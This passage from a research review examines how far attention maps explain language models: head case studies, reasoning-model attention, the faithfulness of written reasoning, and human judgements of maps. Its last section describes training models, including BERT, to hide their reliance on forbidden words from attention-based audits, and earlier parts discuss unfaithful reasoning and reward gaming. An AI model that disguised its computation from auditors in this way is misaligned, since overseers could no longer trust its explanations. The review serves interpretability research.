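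*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers an alternative to sparse autoencoders. It splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components, and reports that some of these components in large language models correspond to categories of meaning.

### What the tool displays

HeadVis users can sort heads by statistics such as the induction score, which is the average attention weight in the cells where a head that copies text literally would put its attention. They can then browse a head's maps on many texts and look up which feature pairs contribute to the attention in a particular cell. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool was available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals.

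According to the documentation for *headvis*, Anthropic's public code, the feature analysis needs a separately trained dictionary. Without one, users have only the maps, the statistics and the plots of the head's vectors.

The tool skips the first row and column when it looks for a head's largest weights, presumably because attention sinks would otherwise dominate. The documentation recommends saving only the largest weights in each row, or only those above a threshold, to keep files small, so a cell may be blank because its weight was too small to be saved.

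### Rhymes, years and line breaks

The poetry head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is a looser kind of induction head. In one poem, it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so the head could not have been matching a repeated word.

From the map alone, the head seems to match rhymes, but it might match any two line endings. The feature pairs support the rhyme explanation. A feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, active at "gleam", interacted with a feature at the source position for a line break after an "ee" sound. The output-value circuit then turned "this token is a line break" into "predict a line break". An ordinary induction head copies a word in the same way, but its matching is stricter. Since "gleam" and "dream" share the spelling "-eam" as well as the sound, a poem that rhymes "dream" with "theme" would be a useful further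 test.

The line-width head is in an early layer. Previous research found that it helps the model track line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues saw two other behaviours in its maps. The model splits years such as 1776 into the tokens "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". The head also connects the parts of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

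To see whether the head itself distinguishes these cases, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the resulting plots, the head's queries, keys and outputs all formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Luger and colleagues use such plots only to generate hypotheses, because a visible difference between clusters may have no effect on the attention scores. Still, they are fairly confident that the head has three unrelated roles. A stronger test would be to build three new heads, one for each role, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output.

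Even here, the maps gave an incomplete description. Both the maps and the feature pairs suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the team put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Examples such as 1776 and 1945 fit either range, so collecting more of them would not have revealed the limit. Readers of the maps also have to look for years where the dark cell is missing. Such cases should be easy to find, because the years 1987 to 1999 are common in modern text.

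### Heads in the middle layers

Maps were less useful for the two middle-layer heads. One was an answer-selection head, known from work on multiple-choice questions. Kamath and colleagues had asked the model to choose the year the Second World War ended. They found heads that matched a "correct answer" feature at 1945 with the model's readiness to give an answer. When they weakened this feature at 1945 and added it to a wrong option, the model's answer shifted.

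On ordinary text, none of the examples with the strongest attention was a multiple-choice question, and the highlighted tokens gave only a vague idea of the head's role. Luger and colleagues say this is typical of heads in the middle layers. Principal component analysis didn't clarify the role either, because the head's vectors formed one continuous cloud.

The feature pairs showed the same pattern in a sentiment-classification task and a conversation between two speakers as in the multiple-choice questions. The head matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content, then copied that content.

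However, the individual features differed from case to case, and the multiple-choice query feature never occurred together with the sentiment key feature. The head could therefore have one general role or many narrow ones. To find out which, the researchers looked for features that the head's key matrix places close to "correct answer". They found other features that mark content as relevant, even though these features are almost perpendicular to one another before the head processes them. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to the year features all concerned years.

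Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single role, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the role precise enough to test. A description like "attends to relevant content" would fit almost any example.

The other middle-layer head mainly connected the names of places, people and teams. In one passage it attended to the basketball player "Kidd" from the team "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although Jason Kidd is better known as a Nets player. This suggested that the head connects things that do not belong together, a behaviour the researchers call same-set suppression.

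The researchers generated 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in the same country when one of them was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If attention were random, the foreign city would rank first in 20 per cent.

The head's query and key matrices explain the result. In the running representation, a country and its own cities have somewhat similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies these matrices, the average is −0.47 for the country's own cities and close to zero for cities in other countries. The head therefore gives the country's own cities lower scores, and the foreign city receives more attention after softmax.

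The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region. The 98 per cent figure therefore describes the head's behaviour only on the artificial sentences.

One puzzling map came from a passage about a trip to Zambia. The head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The strongest feature pair connected Ivory Coast with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and its output-value circuit wrote the Zambian features that the later head read. Information had mixed across layers, so the label "a" was almost useless for interpreting that cell of the map.

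When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. This fits the idea that the head suppresses matches. But the median for 51 other African countries was only 0.27, so most of the fall also occurred with a typical other country, and something about "Ivory Coast" itself must have contributed. Removing the earlier head's output at "a" would test the proposed mechanism more directly.

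Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour was right, and another group when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". A dark cell between a colour and "banana" can therefore indicate either a match or a mismatch, depending on the head.

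### How common several roles are

Four selected heads can't show how often a head has several roles. An older study of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 heads in 12 layers, gives an estimate. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder per layer on the combined outputs of all its heads, before the output projection. Each feature direction consists of one section per head, and they estimated head $k$'s share in feature $i$ from the lengths of these sections:

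$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For each head, the researchers inspected the ten features with the largest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the researchers concluded that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles.

One of these was head 10.2, whose features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and also helps complete web addresses. The researchers checked this without the autoencoder by removing the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 hurt performance most on both tasks.

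The 90 per cent figure is a rough estimate because it depends on what people count as related. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a common pattern in some heads, so "at least" 90 per cent is too strong. For example, someone who saw the answer-selection head's multiple-choice and sentiment features separately might count two roles where there is only one. Conversely, a head whose ten inspected features are closely related may also have another role among the features nobody inspected.

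The study also supports the observation about middle layers. Features in the first four layers mostly concerned single words, pairs of words and grammar, while those in layers 4 to 9 were increasingly abstract. A map that labels positions with words is easier to read when the head responds to the words themselves.

Feature analysis can also distinguish heads with similar attention maps. Layer 5 of GPT-2 Small has two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5. The features suggested that 5.1 mainly copies after longer repeated sequences, while 5.5 also copies after a single repeated token. The researchers took natural texts with longer repetitions and changed one token so that only the last token of the repetition still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token it would have copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. In a map of one of the unchanged texts, one of the heads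 could easily have looked redundant.

In another case, analysing features helped identify information that maps and ablations had left unexplained. When a sentence begins with John and Mary going shopping and ends with John handing some milk to someone, GPT-2 needs to recognise that John is the repeated name and name Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues found features for whether that name first appeared before or after "and". When they used outputs from texts with different names and distances but the same order around "and", the model kept 93 per cent of its average preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 per cent.

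Autoencoders miss part of the computation, however. Across GPT-2's layers, they recovered 76 to 99 per cent of the performance lost when the attention output was set to zero. They also describe only the attention layer's output and do not explain why the heads attended where they did.

### Whether routing would separate the roles

A single attention head can have several roles that the rest of the model can still distinguish. For example, it can write information about years in one direction and information about line breaks in another. Luger and colleagues contrast this with a neuron in a feed-forward network, which can only write more or less of one fixed vector. If a neuron responds to both years and line breaks, later layers need other neurons to tell the two apart.

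SwitchHead is even more flexible, because each head uses one attention matrix with several value and output projections. With four of each, a head would have one query-key circuit but 16 possible output-value circuits. If the line-width head worked this way, the router might choose one output projection for years and another for line breaks. A reader could separate the two roles by sorting the map's rows by the selected projection. Csordás and colleagues saw a hint of this division of roles on ListOps, where the output experts specialised by operation.

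The reasons behind these selections might also be easier to find than those behind attention scores. SwitchHead's router multiplies a token's vector by a column $w_e$ for each expert, so with the autoencoder's features the score is approximately

$$x_tw_e\approx\sum_i f_i(t)\,d_iw_e .$$

Each feature contributes a single term, whereas an attention score requires a term for every pair of features.

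But SwitchHead also uses fewer attention matrices. The 47-million-parameter model has two heads per layer instead of ten, so roles that could have had separate query-key circuits may have to share one. All the projections selected for a receiving token also use the same row of attention weights. Routing might therefore make output-value circuits easier to separate but query-key circuits harder to separate.

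The effects would differ in other designs. In MoA, each expert has its own query projection and map, which may help, although all experts share their keys. In models that route to source tokens, feature pairs can explain the weights only of tokens the router selected, so the selection needs its own analysis. This is straightforward for MoBA, because a block's score is the average of its tokens' scores, and each feature pair's contribution can be averaged the same way. DeepSeek's indexer replaces negative products with zero, so the pairs' contributions add up this way only for indexer heads with positive products.

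No study seems to have tested whether routed attention heads have fewer roles than ordinary ones. The closest evidence, from feed-forward experts, is mixed.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or an element of computer code. Neurons in routed experts did better than those in ordinary feed-forward networks, especially in models that used a small fraction of their experts per token. OLMoE, with about one billion active parameters, did better than the unrouted OLMo model with seven billion. The comparison may favour routing, though, because the researchers took the best result over all layers and experts, which gave the routed models more chances to produce a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on tokens its router had sent it, which may have made the concepts easier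 to distinguish.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that experts handle a wide mix of content. For each expert in one layer of the model gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. An expert's features fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with one group for an expert with a single coherent subject and about 16.6 for random features. They argue that combining unrelated subjects can be efficient, because subjects that rarely occur together don't interfere with each other. The same reasoning could apply to attention experts.

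The two findings can both be true, because an expert may receive several unrelated kinds of token and use different neurons for each. For attention, knowing which expert the router selected would then narrow down the role without identifying it.

The router in *Directional Routing in Transformers* (Taylor, 2026) acts on attention heads. It removes certain learned directions from each head's output, depending on the text, rather than selecting heads or tokens. Switching this mechanism off reduced accuracy on an induction task from 93.4 per cent to zero. Removing the three heads whose behaviour best matched the task, identified as induction heads, left accuracy at 92.5 per cent, while removing a set of control heads lowered it further, to 86.6 per cent.

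Taylor trained each model only once and did not count the roles of individual heads. Switching the router off may exaggerate its importance, as replacing a head's output with zero can. When he set all the router's weights to 0.5 in a test of factual recall, the probability of the correct answer fell only from 0.00119 to 0.00084, whereas switching the router off reduced it to almost zero.

Researchers could test directly whether routing separates a head's roles by applying the methods used on Claude and GPT-2 to a routed model. In SwitchHead, they could plot a head's queries, keys and outputs and colour each point by the selected projections. If the points clustered by colour, the router would be separating the head's roles. They could also train autoencoders on SwitchHead and on a standard model of the same size, then have people judge how many roles each head or projection has without knowing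 which model it comes from.

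## Attention maps of models that reason step by step

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can plot attention between whole steps as well as between single words. If a dark cell links the final answer to the step that determined it, the map seems to show the reasoning itself. Several recent studies test parts of this idea, some on text and some on images. None of them presents its models as having routed attention. One describes "routing heads", but no router selects these heads. They are named for their function, which is to control whether information from the image or from memory reaches the answer.

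Suppose someone asks a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero of the whole number doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model writes "The first digit needs only three bits" and later answers 19, and a head attends strongly from the answer to that sentence. A reader might draw three conclusions:

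- The model looked at the step, meaning that at least one head gave it a large attention weight.
- The model used the step's content, so a different sentence there would have changed the answer.
- The written step describes the computation. The model really reached 19 by dropping the leading zero, and did not recall the answer first and then write a justification.

An attention weight shows only that the model attended to a sentence in its written reasoning. Researchers need an intervention to show that the model used the sentence's content, and they need evidence about how the model reached its answer to show that the sentence describes the model's computation.

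### Heads that follow the reasoning

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. These are smaller Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that learned to reason from R1's outputs.

They first checked whether the written reasoning helps. To make the models skip it, they inserted a line in which the model states that it has finished thinking. Without reasoning, R1-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 94.1 to 77.5 per cent, and the two Qwen models lost about 10 points each. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reasoning a little, because the team discarded unfinished responses. In their main run, 88 of R1-Llama-8B's 500 attempts with reasoning hit the length limit, compared with 10 without it.

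They then added up the attention that answer tokens give to each part of the text. Answer tokens gave a substantial share to the reasoning, though less than to the answer itself. The ten heads that gave the reasoning the largest share, which the team call Reasoning-Focus Heads, were mostly in the middle layers.

A head's total attention to the reasoning can be large just because the reasoning is long. If the question has 100 tokens, the reasoning 1,600 and the answer 300, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all 2,000 puts 80 per cent of it on the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found early-layer heads like this, with nearly uniform attention to punctuation and prepositions. They consider the middle-layer heads less affected. Dividing each head's share by the share expected from an even spread would remove this bias from the ranking.

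In most of the printed maps of selected middle-layer heads, a dark line slopes down from the top left of the region where answer tokens attend to reasoning tokens. The head attends to the start of the reasoning when the answer begins, and to later parts as the answer proceeds. Length can't explain this pattern. Some maps have several parallel lines, which the team interpret as alternative solutions or checks.

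This is good evidence that these heads attended to particular steps in order, but weaker evidence of reasoning. An answer often restates the solution in the same order, so a head that locates the passage being restated would produce the same slope. The team found little overlap between these heads and induction heads, but they identified induction heads using short, exact repetitions such as counting sequences. That method could miss a head that matches more loosely, like the poetry head in Claude.

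Zhang and colleagues also observe that the lines often end near words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where the model starts to reconsider. They don't report how often this would happen by chance. One of their examples contains so many of these words that almost any endpoint would be close to one.

### A map used to explain a mistake

In one case, the team used a map to look for the source of an error. The problem was to simplify

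$$4(3r^3+5r-6)-6(2r^3-r^2+4r)$$

and write the result as $Ar^2+Br+C$. The correct answer is $6r^2-4r-24$, but R1-Qwen-1.5B lost the constant and wrote "C is 0". The average map over all heads showed mostly attention to nearby words. One Reasoning-Focus Head attended from the mistake to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and can be ignored, with about five times the average weight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the vanished cubic term with the constant.

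The printed reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. Before it wrote "C is 0", the model had given the simplified expression as $6r^2-4r$, without the −24. The constant in that expression is 0, so the statement follows from the model's previous line. The model made the mistake earlier, when it combined the terms.

According to the paper's appendix, the same head also attended strongly to the correct constant, −24. If the model had answered −24, a reader could have cited that cell as the reason it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later feed-forward network may have mishandled the information. One could test their explanation of the error by removing the remark about $0r^3$ and checking whether the model still writes "C is 0".

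### Changing the conclusion of the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that strong attention does not guarantee that the answer depends on the reasoning, so they also ran an intervention. They used pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They edited the reasoning for both questions so that each ended with a conclusion in the same format.

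The model then processed the hexagon text, but at the token that states the conclusion, the researchers replaced its running representation in one layer with the one from the pentagon text. If $D$ is the model's score for 5 minus its score for 6, the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{hexagon}}}{D_{\text{pentagon}}-D_{\text{hexagon}}} .$$

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model prefers 5 as strongly as it does for the pentagon.

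The effect reached about 0.5, meaning the patch moved $D$ about halfway from its hexagon value to its pentagon value. The paper calls this highly effective in flipping the answer, but a halfway shift doesn't always flip it. If $D$ is 4 for the pentagon and −4 for the hexagon, the halfway point is 0 and the patched model favors neither answer. If the values are 6 and −2, the halfway point is 2 and the model switches to 5. A partial effect is not surprising, since the rest of the hexagon reasoning was still there.

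This result supports the claim that the answer uses content from the reasoning. But that content is a stated conclusion, and copying a conclusion is easier than using an intermediate step. The effect was stronger when the conclusion had the same "boxed" format as the final answer, and the team suggest that induction heads may have helped copy it.

The experiment also changed the whole representation at a position, not the output of individual heads. In the middle layers, roughly where the Reasoning-Focus Heads are, the effect moved from the reasoning to the last tokens of the answer. That fits with these heads carrying the information, but the team did not trace which components carry it.

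### Sentences that attract later attention

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared attention with two kinds of intervention on the same reasoning. The study used a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters and ten difficult mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

"Thought Anchors" converts each head's attention map into a map of sentences by averaging the attention weights between the tokens of each pair of sentences. For each sentence, it then averages the attention received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which the paper calls receiver heads, give most of this distant attention to a few sentences.

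The same heads tended to stand out on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between two halves of the data. The 16 most selective heads also tended to favour the same sentences. Their average correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

Averaging over pairs of tokens avoids the bias towards long segments, but on its own it still favours early sentences. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each source token a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$, so weights shrink as the text grows. In a text of 4,000 tokens, the average attention from later tokens would be about three times as high for a source token at position 100 as for one at position 3,000.

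Receiver heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out calculations. To find out whether the favoured sentences matter, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue from each point 100 times. They compared the final answers when the model kept the original sentence $S$ with those when it wrote a sentence $T$ of different meaning:

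$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(\text{answer}\mid T)\;\Vert\;p(\text{answer}\mid S)\,\bigr].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two distributions of answers are. If the model always answers either 19 or 20, and answers 19 in 80 per cent of continuations with the original sentence and in 40 per cent without it, the importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

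Planning and doubt again scored higher than calculation, but the ranking depends on what is measured. When the researchers forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations changed the answer most. An earlier plan may make a calculation almost inevitable, while the calculation itself supplies the result needed for the answer.

For individual sentences, receiver-head attention was only weakly correlated with a sentence's effect on later ones. The average rank correlation was 0.22, so one ranking accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. These maps can therefore suggest which kinds of sentence matter, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular sentence did. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (April 2026) nevertheless uses receiver-head attention to identify influential sentences.

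In the other intervention, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from rewriting sentences, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. The team consider this substantial because rewriting a sentence captures its whole influence, including effects that pass through later sentences, while blocking attention is meant to isolate its direct influence.

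Both interventions support the claim that the model used certain sentences, but they don't confirm individual cells of a receiver head's map, because rewriting a sentence changes the text for all heads and blocking it cuts off all heads at once. The team also found that removing receiver heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but this can't show that the favoured sentences are the reason for the larger drop.

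A routed model would need different baselines for these statistics. In Native Sparse Attention, for example, heads could seem to attend mostly to the same early sentences partly because they share a set of selected blocks that always includes the first block.

### Looking back at an image

Vision-language models can also reason in words about an image, and they may gradually lose touch with the image as the text grows. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, looked for moments when a model returns to it. They added up each token's attention to the image, averaged the result over the heads in the middle third of the layers, and compared this value $C_t$ with its average $b_t$ over the previous 16 tokens:

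$$z_t=\frac{\max(0,\;C_t-b_t)}{b_t}.$$

If attention to the image rises from its average of 0.10 to 0.15, $z_t$ is 0.5. The team call a large $z_t$ a revisit peak.

Blocking attention to the image at these peaks lowered accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual errors, by 4.8 percentage points on average across three models. Blocking it at other, randomly chosen positions lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. In failed attempts, strengthening attention to the image where a peak would be expected raised accuracy by 2.9 points. Strengthening it at random positions lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

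These results support the claim that the models used information from the image when their attention returned to it. But a peak by definition has more attention to the image than the tokens just before it, so blocking attention there probably also removes more of it than blocking attention at a random position. A comparison with positions where attention is equally high but steady would show whether the return itself matters. Kang and colleagues say that raw attention strength does not explain their signal, but their main table compares the signal only with the model's uncertainty, the margin between its top predictions and the size of its internal vectors.

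A few attention heads produced much of the signal. Switching off the top ten reproduced most of the accuracy loss from blocking attention to the image. Their share of the signal rose from 34 per cent before reinforcement learning to 54 per cent after training with RECAP, the team's method, so training produced part of this concentration.

When the final answer is correct, RECAP gives more credit to the reasoning steps that lead up to a revisit peak. It treats the peaks as fixed measurements so that training can't improve the score just by creating more of them. When the team removed this safeguard, the revisit signal reached its maximum within about 500 training steps. Accuracy was 60.8 per cent, compared with 66.6 for the full method and 60.1 before reinforcement learning. The model had apparently learned to attend to the image without making much better use of it, although less stable training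 may also have lowered accuracy.

### Equally sharp attention in random places

Some vision-language models do part of their reasoning without words. They generate a series of internal vectors, called latent slots, between a start marker and an end marker. Developers often assume that the slots work like a sketchpad for visual evidence. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Beyond Visual Memory* on three methods, including their own, MVH, which they designed to make the slots as likely as possible to work this way.

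The contents of the slots hardly mattered. Replacing them with zeros, random numbers or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. With the markers alone, most versions of MVH and of an earlier method, ILVR, solved 78 to 100 per cent of the questions that they got right with latent reasoning but wrong without it.

The attention patterns looked more promising because, in late layers of MVH and ILVR, attention was concentrated on fewer parts of the image while the models generated slots than while they answered. A reader could easily conclude from the maps that the models were inspecting the relevant object.

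To test this, Guo and colleagues switched latent reasoning off and changed only how the answer tokens divided their attention among parts of the image. The total attention to the image stayed the same. They used the model's own pattern from the latent steps, an equally concentrated pattern at random places, or an ideal pattern on the object in question. The table gives the percentage of questions recovered, out of those that the model had answered correctly only with latent reasoning:

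| Model | Questions | Own pattern | Random places | Ideal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, first training stage | 45 | 47 | 42 | 60 |
| MVH, after reinforcement learning | 18 | 39 | 33 | 56 |
| ILVR, first training stage | 78 | 36 | 33 | 49 |

The model's own pattern did only 3 to 6 points better than random places, and all three confidence intervals for the difference include zero. The interval for the smallest group runs from −11 to +23 points, so a useful advantage is still possible. Guo and colleagues note that the result does not show that the two patterns are equivalent.

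They conclude that changing attention has a causal effect, because all the recovery rates are clearly above zero. But zero is a very low baseline here, because the test contains only questions that the model gets wrong without latent reasoning. Any disturbance that changes its answers will correct some of them. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time on a question with four options. Repeating the test on questions that the model already answers correctly would show how many right answers the same changes make wrong.

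Even ideal attention recovered only 49 to 60 per cent of the questions, so attending to the right place was often not enough. The experiment gives good evidence that the models attended to the image more narrowly during latent steps, but little evidence that where they attended produced the gain.

### Similar attention, different answers

Conversely, a head can affect the answer while its attention barely changes. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models images of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry in the image is or what colour strawberries usually are. The models answered with a colour without writing out any steps, so the study concerns how models use an image, not written reasoning.

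The team copied head outputs between runs with the two questions to find the heads that controlled the choice. They then zeroed the outputs of the most influential heads at the final token. When the question was about the usual colour, zeroing them changed 68 to 96 per cent of the answers from the usual colour to the one in the image. When the question was about the image, it changed only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers. The analysis included only images on which the model had originally answered both questions correctly.

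In the Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT models, the influential heads gave on average 19 to 24 percentage points more attention to the image when the question was about the image, so their maps indicate which source the model is using. In the two PaliGemma models, this share hardly changed, and the heads attended mainly to the image for both questions. Yet removing the influential heads changed 96 per cent of the usual-colour answers in the smaller model and 89 per cent in the larger.

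Lietzow and colleagues conclude that PaliGemma's heads collect different information from the tokens they attend to. This is plausible, because the vectors at those positions can change with the question. However, the team measured only the total attention to the image, which would stay the same if a head's attention moved from the strawberry to the background. Confirming that the heads attend to the same places would require comparing attention at individual image positions.

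The heads that the team call routing heads influence the answer indirectly, and later "writing heads" write the colour into the running representation. SwitchHead has a real router, which could produce a result similar to PaliGemma's by choosing a different output projection.

### Whether the written steps describe the computation

These studies offer almost no evidence that a written step describes how the model computed its answer. Suppose that changing "The first digit needs only three bits" to "Every digit needs four bits" changes the model's answer from 19 to 20. The model used the sentence, but it may have written the original version after it had already reached 19 in some other way.

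Human judges in the RECAP study ranked written reasoning by how well it referred to the right parts of the image, and preferred RECAP's in 62 per cent of cases. The judges compared the text only with the image, so reasoning that describes the image accurately can still be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

Some earlier tests address the claim more directly. Zhang and colleagues describe one in which researchers give a model the same question with and without a hint, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the written steps omit something that influenced the result. An attention map could help find such cases by showing attention to a hint that the reasoning never mentions, but researchers would still have to change the hint to show that it mattered. Other tests cut the reasoning short, insert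 mistakes or paraphrase it, but critics argue that these mainly measure whether a model is consistent with itself.

The order in which features become active could also provide evidence. If researchers found a feature for the answer 19 already active before the model wrote about the first digit, the sentence about that digit would be unlikely to describe how the model first reached 19. Rewriting sentences gives a rougher indication of when an answer is settled. Bogdan and colleagues excluded from their analysis every sentence after the point at which the model gave the same answer in more than 98 per cent of its continuations. Such a sentence may look like a decisive check, and later tokens may attend to it strongly, but the answer was already almost certain before the model wrote it.

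## What people conclude when shown attention maps

Designers who present an attention map as insight into a model rely on readers to draw the right conclusion. Researchers have shown these maps to crowd workers, students and doctors, usually as text in which a stronger colour marks a larger attention weight. In most studies they asked whether the highlighted words made sense, but they less often checked whether the readers' conclusions about the model were correct.

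### Sensible maps that miss the influential word

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, used LSTMs with a single attention layer to classify how one party in a sentence feels about another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, the word "respect" expresses the sentiment of "I" toward "my collaborator".

One version learned its attention in the usual way. For the other, people had marked the words that justified each answer, and training pushed the model to attend to them:

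$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+0.3\;\mathrm{KL}(A\,\Vert\,\hat A).$$

Here $\hat A$ is the model's attention and $A$ is attention divided equally among the marked words. On MPQA, a collection of annotated news texts, this raised accuracy from 62.4 to 68.7 per cent when the model chose between positive, negative and neutral.

Crowd workers then saw both models' maps for 200 examples and made about 700 judgements. They found the trained attention sensible 93.3 per cent of the time and the untrained attention 87.9 per cent. They judged the trained attention better in 34.7 per cent of comparisons, the untrained attention better in 18.0 per cent, and the rest a draw.

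Zhong and colleagues looked for the word the model relied on most by replacing each word in turn with a placeholder and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. In the trained model, the most influential word ranked about 17th by attention on average. The words ranked above it held 68.8 per cent of the attention, compared with an expected 50 per cent if the ranking were random. A reader who searched the attention map for the most influential word, starting with the word that had the most attention, would therefore have done worse than by chance.

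The two results are compatible because the workers could not see the model's confidence change, so they could judge whether a map was plausible but not whether it was faithful. A map that highlights "dissatisfaction" looks equally sensible whether the model's confidence depends on that word or on the name of a country. The workers also saw only examples that both models had classified correctly with a confidence above 0.5, so they never judged a map for a misclassified example.

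Zhong and colleagues suspect that the marked passages were too long. The passages averaged more than four words and included unnecessary ones, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". But their length can't be the whole explanation. If attention falls almost evenly on a four-word passage and the most influential word is equally likely to be any of the four, the words ranked above it hold 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the attention, or 37.5 per cent on average. For the figure to reach 68.8 per cent, attention must often have fallen outside the marked passage, or the most influential word must often have been outside it.

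Attention can also become more plausible and more faithful at the same time. In a second dataset, about whether one thing helps or harms another, the marked passages averaged fewer than two words. Training on them reduced the attention above the most influential word from 78 to 10 per cent for correct predictions. Training on 100 marked examples was enough to reduce it to 12 per cent. In a sentence claiming that socialised medicine will hurt Medicare, attention moved from "Medicare" to "hurt".

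Human ratings could not have revealed the difference between the two datasets. In their review of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), Bibal, Cardon and colleagues conclude that such ratings can assess whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), annotators judged the three most heavily weighted words in each text. The original weights generally made sense to them and shuffled ones did not, but the model's answers on film reviews usually stayed correct after shuffling.

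### Hiding a word from the map

If readers judge a model by its highlighted words, a developer might train it to highlight harmless ones. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did this by choosing a set of forbidden words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\ln\Bigl(1-\sum_{i\in\text{forbidden}}\alpha_i\Bigr).$$

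The expression in brackets is the attention left for all other words. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 4.6 when forbidden words receive 99 per cent of the attention, 0.69 at 50 per cent and 0.01 at 1 per cent. For models with many heads, the team penalised either the average over heads or, in case an auditor inspected heads individually, the head that gave forbidden words the most attention.

Accuracy shows whether the models still used the forbidden words. The table compares models that never saw these words with models that did, with and without the penalty ($\lambda=0.1$). The figures in brackets are the forbidden words' share of attention.

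| Model and task | Accuracy without forbidden words | Ordinary training | Training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, surgeon or physician | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| LSTM, gender from pronouns | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (below 0.000001%) |
| LSTM, sentiment of a film review | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |
| BERT, sentiment of a film review | 50.4% | 90.8% (59.0%) | 90.9% (below 0.01%) |

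The pronoun task is the clearest case, because a model that had stopped using pronouns should score about 63 per cent, and the penalised model still scored 100. In the sentiment task, the forbidden words were the whole review, and the only other text was an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. The LSTM lost much of its accuracy on this task, so it seems to have partly stopped using the forbidden words, while BERT kept using them.

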